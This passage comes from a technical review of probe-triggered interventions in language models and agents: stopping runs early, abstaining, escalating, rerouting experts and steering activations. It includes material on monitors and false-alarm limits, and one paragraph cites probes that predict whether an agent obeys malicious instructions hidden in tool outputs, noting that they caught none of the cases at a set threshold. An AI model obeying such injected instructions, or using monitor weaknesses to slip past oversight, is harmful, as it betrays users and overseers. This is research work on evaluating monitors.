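A change in task difficulty can cause larger errors. Suppose a team calibrates a probe on tasks of which 60% fail, then uses it on easier tasks of which only 20% fail. In the first set, the base odds of failure were 1.5 to 1, and a score of 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1. In the second, the base odds are 1 to 4. If the probe separates failures from successes as well as before, the same score means odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% risk of failure. The rule still stops a run with that score, even though continuing it is worth 4.2.

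Stopping partway can also do harm. An agent may have cancelled an old booking without making the new one, or told a customer that a refund is on its way. If having to clear up the half-finished work lowers the value of stopping from 0 to −S, the threshold becomes (V − c + S) / (V + H). It is 0.92 when S is 2 and reaches 1 when S is 3, at which point abandoning the run is never better than continuing. The experiments below take place in test environments where nobody has to clear up, so they test abandonment with S at 0, the most favourable case for it.

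### The signal in coding agents

Coding agents are an obvious place to try intervening early, since a failing run can take dozens of steps. Daniel Vaughan's *Latent Programming Horizons*, a blog post for users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, cites the probes that Silva and colleagues trained on agents' activations as grounds for doing so. It includes a script that warns the agent when the number of failing tests rises over three edits in a row. The script doesn't read activations, and Vaughan reports no trial of it.

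Silva and colleagues did not stop any runs. Their main probe estimates whether the current code is correct. This differs from q in the abort rule, because the code often still fails its tests partway through a successful run. Their probes that predict whether later code will be correct come closer to estimating q, but for one of the two agents, the AUROC at 25 steps ahead was only about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. The correctness probes carried over fairly well between benchmarks, with AUROC falling by 0.04 to 0.09 without retraining.

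### How much computation stopping saves

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final outcome of a run, then used recorded runs to simulate stopping early. Their agents, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, crafted items in a text game or shopped in a simulated online store. After each of the first six rounds, a logistic regression estimated the risk of failure from the residual stream at the last token of the agent's action, and the simulation ended the run if the risk was above that round's threshold. False alarms add up over the rounds, so the researchers chose the six thresholds together to let a given share of the runs that would have succeeded pass all six checks.

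When the target was to keep 90% of successful runs, stopping runs early saved 25 to 60% of generated tokens across six combinations of agent and environment. The savings were 14 to 45% at a 95% target and 7 to 32% at 97%. Stopping saved less when the score used only behaviour, such as error messages and token probabilities. For one agent in the online store, it saved 9.9% at the 95% target, compared with 41.6% when the score included activations. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, the smallest agent succeeded too rarely for the researchers to set an aggressive threshold safely, and stopping saved only 1 to 4%. Ruan and colleagues did not test what new attempts using the saved computation would achieve.

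Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, did test new attempts, using coding agents and a small monitor that reads their text. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of its tasks without the monitor. The last column uses the values from the example above (10 for a success, 2 for the harm of a finished failure) and counts the average resources used by a whole run as 1.

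| Target false-alarm rate | Failing runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that would have failed | Tokens saved | Net value per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% | +0.09 |
| 10% | 45.5% | 69.7% | 28.0% | −0.08 |
| 25% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 49.0% | −0.65 |

With these values, only the strictest setting gives a net benefit, although it saves the fewest tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% at that setting, so a simple limit on run length would achieve more than half of the saving.

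At the 25% setting, the published percentages imply that the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 80 would have succeeded. Restarting all 194 from scratch turned 23 failures into successes and 22 successes into failures, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. In another version, the new run could inspect and adopt the old run's code changes. This turned 33 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. It raised the success rate to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens than the plain agent.

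The system lost 15 of the 80 runs that would have succeeded when it saved the agent's half-finished code changes at the moment of the alarm, and 7 when it let the agent finish its edits first. These counts are small, and at the 10% setting the two versions had almost the same success rate.

### One threshold on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same runs they report results on, though a check with separate tasks gave similar figures. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fixed theirs in advance, on other tasks, at a level that should stop about 5% of successful runs. Their monitor consists of five fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models that read an agent's last three steps. They used it with one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, on two collections of software tasks, and the monitor's AUROC was almost the same on both (0.62 and 0.61).

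| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 6 of 119 | 30 of 69 |
| Successful runs stopped | 3 of 306 | 40 of 144 |
| Change in cost per solved task | −4.5% | −24.2% |

On SWE-bench Pro, more than half of the runs that the monitor stopped would have succeeded. This may be partly because successful runs there are longer, so the monitor checks them more often.

The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, because spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by only 28%. That measure suits someone who can replace the lost successes by running the agent on other tasks, but not someone who needed these particular tasks done, since 40 fewer of them were solved. Liang and colleagues warn that stopping early can silently lower an agent's success rate.

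The study also tested large language models as monitors. Claude Opus 5 had the best AUROC, 0.747, on runs by another Claude model. It avoided 16% of the agent's costs, but its own fees came to 45% of them, so each solved task became a third more expensive. A probe has an advantage here because it reuses activations the agent's model has already computed.

Agents can also judge for themselves when to abandon a run. In *BAGEN* (2026), five models estimated mid-run whether they could still finish within budget. Stopping each run the first time the model judged the task "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models recognised most failures late. In runs that would fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

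### A monitor with a limit on false alarms

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple stopping rule called the CRC Monitor. A separate verifier model scores the text at every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, which is set by a statistical method called conformal risk control (CRC). The monitor doesn't read activations, but the same rule would work with a probe's score.

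To set the threshold, the operator collects a calibration set of n solutions known to be right and counts how many of them, k, each candidate threshold would have stopped. A candidate is acceptable if (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no higher than the chosen limit on the false-alarm rate. With 100 right solutions and a limit of 20%, an acceptable threshold stops at most 19. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average across calibration sets, but the rate from one particular set can be higher. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a more cautious version that keeps the rate within the limit with high confidence, and it caught fewer errors.

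*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the paper, gives detection rates for the MATH dataset at the 20% limit. The lower rows of the table are calculated from these rates, assuming a false alarm rate of exactly 20%.

| | Mistral-7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved without the monitor | 26% | 90% |
| Wrong solutions caught | about 80% | about 75% |
| Correct alarms per 100 problems | 59 | 7.5 |
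| False alarms per 100 problems | 5 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 92% | 29% |

The two detection rates are similar, but for Claude Haiku about seven in ten alarms would stop a correct solution. Under the abort rule with a threshold of 0.75, acting on the alarm makes sense for Mistral but not for Claude Haiku, where an alarm might at most justify a further check. The monitor also depends heavily on its verifier. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitor caught only 32% of the harmful ones at the same limit.

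### Withholding doubtful answers

The abort rule becomes simpler once the model has produced an answer, because no further computation is needed. Withholding the answer is then better when its chance of being wrong is above V / (V + H), where H is now the harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 25%.

Researchers call this selective answering and describe it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold for withholding reduces coverage and, if the signal predicts errors, also reduces risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the system withholds the answers with the worst scores first.

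| Coverage | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 10% |
| 50% | 25 | 325 | 5% |

A useless signal would leave the risk at 20% at every level of coverage, and a perfect one would bring it to zero at 80% coverage. The first step down the curve removes 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. The next step removes 55 wrong answers and 245 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about four and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

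An operator can also put a statistical limit on the risk. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests thresholds in sequence, as Dong and colleagues did for early exit, but limits the error rate among the answers given. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the standard version of the test requires at least 738 answered calibration questions, even if every answer is correct. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar limit to a language model that grades answers. If the grader's uncertainty is too high, it searches the web, and if the uncertainty is still too high, it passes the case to a person.

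It matters which errors the limit covers. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), a paper on security alerts, recommends reporting the errors in automated decisions directly, because a common alternative also counts errors on alerts that the system would have left undecided.

A probe that is useless for steering can still help decide when a model should abstain, as a later section describes. But the published risk doesn't count the correct answers that the system withheld. The operator gets a lower error rate because users whose questions the probe scores as difficult get no answer. If those users mostly ask about one subject or write in one language, they bear most of the harm, even when the average over all users looks acceptable.

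### Passing the case to another model

Escalation replaces no answer with a second opinion. If F is the number of flagged cases, the change in right answers is

F × (fallback's accuracy on the flagged cases − first model's accuracy on them)

In the example above, the system flags 200 answers at 80% coverage, and 80 of them are right. Suppose the fallback gets 90% of those 80 cases right and 40% of the other 120. That makes 72 + 48 = 120 right answers, a gain of 40. A weaker fallback that gets 65% and 20% right produces 52 + 24 = 76 right answers, 4 fewer than the first model got on its own.

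A fallback's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on flagged cases, because these are harder than average and both models may fail on the same ones. Suppose the fallback also gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would get 160 of the 200 flagged cases right, a gain of 80. If it shared three-quarters of the first model's errors, it would get about 105 right, a gain of 25. An operator can measure the real figure by testing the fallback on a sample of flagged cases with known answers.

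A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes only the doubtful cases to a stronger one. If the strong model costs ten times as much and receives 20% of the cases, the average cost per case is three times that of the cheap model, instead of ten times. The scheme that Piotrowski and colleagues built around LiLaVe works similarly and uses activations, but its second stage is a vote among more answers from the same model. For coding agents, Liang and colleagues mention SWE-Router, which examines a partly finished run to decide whether the cheaper model should continue or a stronger one should take over. If the stronger model takes over, it must either inherit the half-finished edits or discard them.

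### When the fallback is a person

A reviewer's accuracy depends on how many cases arrive. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day and flags 20% of them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so the service needs 21 reviewers. With only ten, the queue grows by more than 1,000 cases a day. The reviewers can either hurry or let users wait. Hurrying could turn the first fallback in the example above into the second, and the service would then give more correct answers if it escalated fewer of them.

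False alarms also take up reviewers' time, and a probe's AUROC is a poor guide to how many there will be. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained probes to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Predicting obedience is different from predicting correctness, but the problem of setting a threshold is the same. Gao counted alarms over ten attempts at each task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%, so reviewers would have had about twice as many false alarms to check as planned.

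Repeated warnings are a burden even when each one is brief. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a probe on a robot-control model that picked out the steps shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. With normal camera images, the probe still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per task, although the robot completed 57% of its tasks. Anyone supervising several such robots would soon have to ignore some of the warnings. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers should therefore set the threshold by how many cases the reviewers can check properly, and send them the cases where a person is most likely to improve the answer. These aren't always the cases with the highest predicted risk, since a person may also be unable to solve the hardest ones.

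## Changing which experts process a token

A system can also respond to a suspected error by rerouting the token to different experts, which requires neither a second attempt nor another model. Researchers have raised accuracy by a few points with rerouting, but they applied it to every question, not only to those where a probe predicted an error.

### How the router picks experts

In an ordinary language model, each layer has one large sub-network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer, so it uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token.

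Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard design. The router multiplies the token's current vector by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score per expert. The model runs the k experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs using the weights

weight of expert i = e^(score of i) / Σ e^(score of j), summed over the k chosen experts

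The result goes into the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, and runs the two with the highest scores. If the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, it runs A and B, with weights of 62% and 38%. Adding 0.8 to C's score makes it run A and C instead, with weights of 55% and 45%. The next layer then receives a different vector, so its router may also pick different experts. An intervention can raise or lower some scores, as here, or replace all of them with scores recorded in another run.

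### Correctness in the router's scores

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested whether the router's scores contain a correctness signal. It used 290 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The two solutions in each pair are identical up to one step, which is right in one and wrong in the other. The models judged whether that step was correct rather than solving the problems themselves. A logistic regression on the router's scores in one layer separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.801 to 0.884 across eight models.

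The vector that enters the router was a slightly better source, with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.915. This makes sense because the scores are a linear function of that vector, so a linear probe on the vector can find anything that one on the scores can. Part of the signal comes from the wording of the step. For five of the models, a predictor that used only the step's words reached an AUROC of 0.743, and the router probes beat it by 0.057 to 0.124.

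### Replacing the scores

Du and colleagues then replaced the router's scores while a model judged a step with scores recorded while it judged a different step, which they call the donor. The input text stayed the same. They measured how strongly the model preferred "incorrect" to "correct", and whether its preferred verdict changed.

A change towards the donor's label doesn't prove that the scores carry information about correctness. Suppose the model's preference for "incorrect" is +2 on the incorrect step and −2 on the correct one. An intervention that destroys both judgments moves both values to 0, so each moves two units towards the other step's label.

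Du and colleagues therefore ran a second test with two donors from another problem, one right and one wrong. If the router's scores convey correctness, the wrong donor should make the model more inclined to answer "incorrect" about the same step. The table shows results for nine models, with the first test in the middle column and the second in the last column.

| What they replaced | Verdicts that changed | Models in which the donor's correctness had a clear effect |
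|---|---|---|
| Router scores, one layer | 0.5–2.6% | 0 of 9 |
| Router scores, all layers | 6–23% | 1 of 9 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 7–54% | 8 of 9 |

Replacing the scores in one layer changed which experts the model used in 35 to 93% of cases but rarely affected the verdict. Replacing them in all layers shifted every model's judgments more than random changes of the same size did, though only barely for OLMoE. The donor's correctness had a clear effect only in GPT-OSS-20B, and that result would probably not have remained significant if Du and colleagues had corrected for testing nine models. The effect in the last row shows that their test can detect a dependence on the donor's correctness, but the comparison isn't exact, because the one-layer donor tests covered only the last token of a step, while the all-layer test covered the whole step.

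In every model, scores from an unrelated problem changed more verdicts (7 to 35%) than scores from the same problem did. On wrong steps, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell by 17 points with scores from right donors and by 15 points with scores from wrong donors, so most of the effect came from the disturbance itself.

### What a changed verdict says about accuracy

Changing a verdict is an improvement only if the original was wrong. The best of the nine models judged 79% of the steps correctly. If an intervention reversed ten of its verdicts at random, it would make about eight correct verdicts wrong and fix about two.

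Accuracy fell in all nine models when Du and colleagues replaced the routing scores in every layer with those from the other solution in the pair. This doesn't show that routing changes are generally harmful, because the other solution always had the opposite label. Whenever the replacement changed a correct verdict to match that label, it made the verdict wrong. The models also only judged existing solutions, so the experiment didn't test whether different experts would help a model write a better one.

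Averages can also hide changes to individual judgments. In a smaller test with errors that language models had made themselves, replacing one layer's scores in Gemma 4 barely shifted its judgments on average. But 30 of the 64 judgments shifted one way and 33 the other, by about a hundred times the average shift.

### Better experts that the router doesn't pick

Yoon and colleagues asked whether a model already contains better experts for a token than the ones its router picks. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in the last layer. They drew each set at random from the 32 experts with the highest scores, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be drawn. They then compared the probability the model gave to the solution's next token under each set.

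They grouped the tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets. The table gives the results in per cent.

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
| Probability with the best set tried | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| How often the router's set was best | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

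On fragile tokens, at least one other set of experts almost always did better, by an average of 20 percentage points. Yoon and colleagues found similar patterns in earlier layers and in three other models.

Their explanation is that training gives the router no information about the experts it doesn't pick. The model never computes those experts' outputs for the token, so the training signal for their scores is zero. Another training term spreads work across the experts, but it depends only on how often the model uses each one, not on which would have predicted the token better.

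The 20-point gap probably overstates what rerouting could achieve. The best of 33 sets will beat a typical one even if all of them are equally good on average. The router's set was among the top ten on 36.7% of fragile tokens, compared with the 30% expected by chance, so it was roughly average. A low-probability token in a correct solution may also be unimportant, because other words might have worked equally well.

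The bigger obstacle to intervening is that detecting a low-probability token is easy but doesn't show which experts to use instead. A layer with 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Yoon and colleagues identified the best of their 33 sets by looking at the next token of a known correct solution, which a system in use can't do. They also didn't examine wrong solutions, where the same change might make the next mistake more likely.

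### A small update to the router

Yoon and colleagues next tested whether a router could learn to pick better experts. They trained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. At each hard token, they compared the router's current set of experts with sampled alternatives. If an alternative gave the correct solution's next token a higher probability, they raised the router's scores for the experts only in that alternative and lowered its scores for the experts only in the current set.

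Yoon and colleagues tested the updated Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, with 160 answers per problem. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is right. The updated models did slightly better at most values of K. Yoon and colleagues present this as evidence that better routing is possible, not as a practical method.

The update's effect on fragile tokens was mixed. On solutions written by the original Qwen model, the router's set was the best one tried 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, but the average probability with that set fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The groups of tokens differ slightly before and after the update. The higher pass@K may therefore have another cause. The update is also permanent and applies to every question, and the results don't include how many questions became harder for the model.

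### Rerouting while the model writes

Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, adjust the routing separately for each question. Their system adds a small correction to each expert's score, choosing corrections that make the question and the response already written more probable. It repeats the adjustment every 128 tokens and needs no labels or examples.

Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 2.6 for OLMoE and 1.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the three models gained 3.7 to 6.7 points, or 6 to 11 more solved tasks.

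The choice of layers affected average accuracy. The system makes larger changes in layers where its measure of the router's confidence is higher. When Su and colleagues changed randomly chosen layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite instead, average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 49.8%. Changing the layers where this measure was lowest reduced it to 49.4%, while changing all layers equally left it about the same, at 50.7%.

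Each adjustment requires more passes through the text. On HumanEval, the method used about four times as much computation as the plain model and took nearly twice as long. A majority vote among three answers used slightly less computation than the method but took longer. The table compares DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy (in per cent) under the two approaches on the benchmarks where a vote is possible.

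| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 72.1 | 22.6 | 50.8 |
| Rerouting | 73.6 | 25.0 | 52.4 |
| Vote among three answers | 75.3 | 26.2 | 51.9 |
| Rerouting and vote | 77.5 | 27.4 | 54.2 |

The vote did better than rerouting on both sets of mathematics problems and doesn't require access to the router. Combining the two gave the best results, so rerouting may still help.

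Su and colleagues report only net accuracy, not how many right answers became wrong. Their results on the 2025 AIME competition suggest that some did, because the share of problems that GPT-OSS-20B solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a drop of one problem out of 30. Majority-vote accuracy on the same problems rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. With so few problems, both changes could be chance, but they would also fit a method that makes a model's answers more consistent, including some wrong ones.

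This method would be an odd choice after an error alarm because it makes the preceding text more probable, whether or not that text is right. If the model has just made a mistake, the adjustment may favour the experts that produced it.

### Boosting the experts for a subject

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied a more specific routing problem in models that accept images. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 92.8% of a set of mathematics problems given as text, but only 87.4 to 89.0% when the same problems were given as pictures of text. In about 70% of the problems it solved only as text, the model had read the picture correctly but then reasoned badly. Xu and colleagues suggest that pictures make the router less likely to choose the experts that are useful for mathematics.

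To find those experts, they compared how often the model used each one on 20 mathematics texts and on general instructions. They then raised these experts' scores in selected layers by a fixed fraction of the scores' standard deviation. This adds little computation at run time, but someone has to know the subject in advance and work out, for each model, which layers to change and how much to raise the scores.

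They compared this with forcing the same experts to the top of the ranking and with raising the scores of the same number of randomly chosen experts. The table gives the average change in accuracy over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the subject's experts | +2.36 | +1.48 | +1.17 |
| Force the subject's experts to the top | +0.73 | −2.82 | −3.25 |
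| Raise random experts | −0.81 | −2.99 | −0.79 |

The random control is good evidence that the choice of experts matters. The choice of example texts matters too. On geometry problems, Llama 4 gained 1.0 point when the examples came from a similar set and lost 1.0 point when they were school arithmetic problems.

The gains are modest, and some rest on very few questions. Qwen3-VL's 2.2-point gain in chemistry corresponds to a rise from 39 to 41 correct answers out of 93. The main results also use the layers and intervention strengths that performed best in tests that appear to include the same benchmarks, so the gains on new questions may be smaller.

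### When an error signal could set off the change

Xu and colleagues also report only net accuracy, which isn't enough to decide whether a trigger would help. Raising the subject's experts increased Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the pictured mathematics problems from 88.2% to 89.4%. If the change made no right answers wrong, it corrected about 10% of the wrong ones, and a trigger couldn't improve on leaving it on all the time. If it made 2% of the right answers wrong, it must have corrected about 25% of the wrong ones, and a perfect trigger would add another 1.8 points by leaving the right answers alone.

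To find out which is true, researchers would have to run each question several times with the change and several times without it, then compare the results. The change would have to correct more flagged answers than it spoils, and do better than an equally large change to random experts. It would also have to beat a majority vote using the same amount of computation.

The trigger should also respond to errors that other experts can correct. Xu and colleagues point out that their method can't help when the model has misread the picture, which happened in about 30% of the problems it solved as text but not as images. An ordinary correctness probe might flag these misreadings as readily as reasoning errors.

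## Steering activations along the direction a probe finds

Activation steering adds a vector directly to the residual stream, whereas rerouting changes which experts compute the next update to it. Early results suggested that a probe could supply a suitable vector. In 2023, Li and colleagues made models more truthful by adding directions they had found with probes. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests also controls whether a model refuses. Attempts to correct wrong answers by steering along a probe's direction have mostly improved accuracy little or not at all, and some have lowered it.

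### The steering operation

At a chosen layer, the software replaces the residual-stream vector h with

h + αv

where v is a vector of length 1 and α is the strength of the push. It usually repeats this at every token the model generates, and the later layers continue from the changed vector. This takes almost no extra computation. Researchers obtain v in several ways:

- Probe weights: the weights w of a linear probe point in the direction in which its score rises fastest.
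- Difference of means: the average activations of one group of cases minus those of another, as in the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.
- Sparse-autoencoder features: a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researcher finds features that are more active in one group and raises their values.
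- Output vectors: the model's final step has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and adding that vector to the last layer's activations makes the token more probable.

If v comes from the probe's weights, steering raises the probe's score at that point whether or not the answer improves.

### A direction that detects without controlling

Suppose a model sorts messages from patients, and its activations are just two numbers. The first, x, reflects how dangerous the described symptoms are. The second, y, determines the reply, and the model recommends urgent care when y is above 0.

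| Message | Activations (x, y) | After adding 4 to x | After adding 2 to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, detected | (3, 1): urgent | (7, 1): urgent | (3, 3): urgent |
| Dangerous, missed | (3, −1): not urgent | (7, −1): not urgent | (3, 1): urgent |
| Harmless | (−3, −1): not urgent | (1, −1): not urgent | (−3, 1): urgent |

A probe that reads x separates dangerous messages from harmless ones perfectly, but adding to x changes no reply because the later layers don't use x to choose the reply. Adding to y for every message corrects the missed case but also creates a false alarm. The probe can still help by determining when to steer. If the software adds 2 to y only where x is above 0, it corrects the missed case without creating the false alarm.

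The direction also depends on which groups are compared. The difference of means between dangerous and harmless messages is (6, 1), mostly along x, while the difference between detected and missed dangers is (0, 2), along y. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and its later layers may use one direction for several purposes, so a push strong enough to change the reply can also disturb other computations.

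### Missed hazards in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models notice more medical hazards. Physicians had judged 144 of the 400 patient messages hazardous and the rest benign. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, and Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts, detected 51. A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

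The researchers count four correction methods. In Steerling, they set the 20 concepts most associated with a type of hazard to a fixed value. In Qwen, they raised 20 sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on hazardous messages. The other two methods, which they call activation patching and truthfulness separator vectors, are nearly the same. Both add the difference between the mean activations for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

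| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Difference of means, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Difference of means, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
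| Difference of means, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Difference of means, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Switching off the hazard concepts corrected some missed hazards, but switching off random concepts corrected more, so these corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. If the hazard concepts drive the model's replies, switching them off should have made it miss more hazards. The concept results cover only the hazards that physicians wrote.

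The sparse-autoencoder result is suspicious because no hazard moved from missed to detected or back, even at double strength or with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the steering, but a programming fault that kept the steering from reaching the model would produce the same result. They don't report testing the code on a behaviour known to respond to steering.

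The strongest setting at layer 23 did help with hazards. If corrections and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about once in 400 experiments, and the researchers tried five strengths. A random direction did harm at strength 5, but they ran out of computing time before testing one at strength 10. They also appear to have tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it, so the gain could be smaller on new messages.

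Basu and colleagues report how steering affected replies to hazards, but not how it affected replies to the 256 benign messages. The vector points from replies that miss a hazard towards replies that raise one, so it may make the model recommend urgent action more often for all messages. Without steering, Qwen handled 216 benign messages correctly. If steering caused false alarms on 15 of those, there would be no net gain in correct replies.

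Missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm, but hazards made up only 6% of the real patient messages in the dataset. At that rate, and with Qwen's overall detection rate, steering would catch about eight hazards per 1,000 messages that Qwen had missed, and miss about two that it had detected. Each percentage point steering added to the false-alarm rate would produce another nine false alarms.

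Some of the corrections may also be only changes in wording. The software counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better list raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 105, which means the model had detected about half of the 79 hazards first counted as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this affects steered and unsteered replies equally, but steering that only changed how the model phrased its advice would still count as a correction.

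The probe's AUROC is also hard to interpret. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages but only 68 of the 256 benign ones, and the rest came from real patients. A classifier that detected only whether a physician wrote the message would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.964 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that vocabulary and style explain much of its performance. Testing it only on the physicians' messages would remove the difference in source.

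Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's detection rate of 45.1% from the AUROC of 98.2% and call the result a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. The two figures measure different things, so their difference has no clear meaning. With the better phrase list, the detection rate would rise to 73%.

### Twenty-nine settings without a gain

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, chose errors on questions that the model can usually answer, which ought to be easier to correct. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA ten times. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong answers longer than 200 tokens "overthinking", whatever the cause of the error. Nearly all the wrong answers were that long.

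The probe for this kind of error is weak. It distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%. In the abstract, Liu describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each group. The body of the paper gives the balanced accuracy as 62.3%, because the probe recognised 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking. A different probe, which separated overthinking from right answers, reached 81.5% at its best layer.

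Liu then steered the model on 1,273 new questions in 29 settings. The settings used differences of means, probe weights, several layers at once, vectors from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. The table shows some of these results, followed by results from two other interventions. Changes are in percentage points, and the rates in the last row are calculated from the published counts.

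| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for each type of failure | −0.2 | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| Overthinking probe's weights, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| Overthinking probe's weights, strength 3 | −3.8 | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Difference of means at five layers | −1.6 | 35.5% | 22.2% |
| Direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 | 28.2% | 33.7% |
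| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Learned non-linear change | +2.8 | 33% | 12% |

Liu found no gain that could be distinguished from chance in any of the 29 settings. A single test could easily miss a two-point gain, but results were similar across nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B, where changes ranged from −0.9 to +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions, steering had no effect or did harm.

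The steering was strong enough to affect the answers, since between 38% and 56% of them changed in the runs that Liu examined closely. In the first row of the table, steering corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 correct ones wrong. Some of these changes would probably have happened without steering, because the unsteered model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

The vectors came from answers sampled at temperature 0.8, while the main tests used 0.1. Correctness directions at the two temperatures had a cosine of only about 0.4, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the failure, because accuracy fell by 6.7 points when Liu steered at 0.8 on 300 questions.

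### Why the general direction did harm

Liu found that 88% of the squared length of an average failure vector lay along a shared direction, which points from wrong answers in general towards right ones. But adding this direction lowered the model's score by 12.1 points and pushed the model towards one answer letter, whatever the question.

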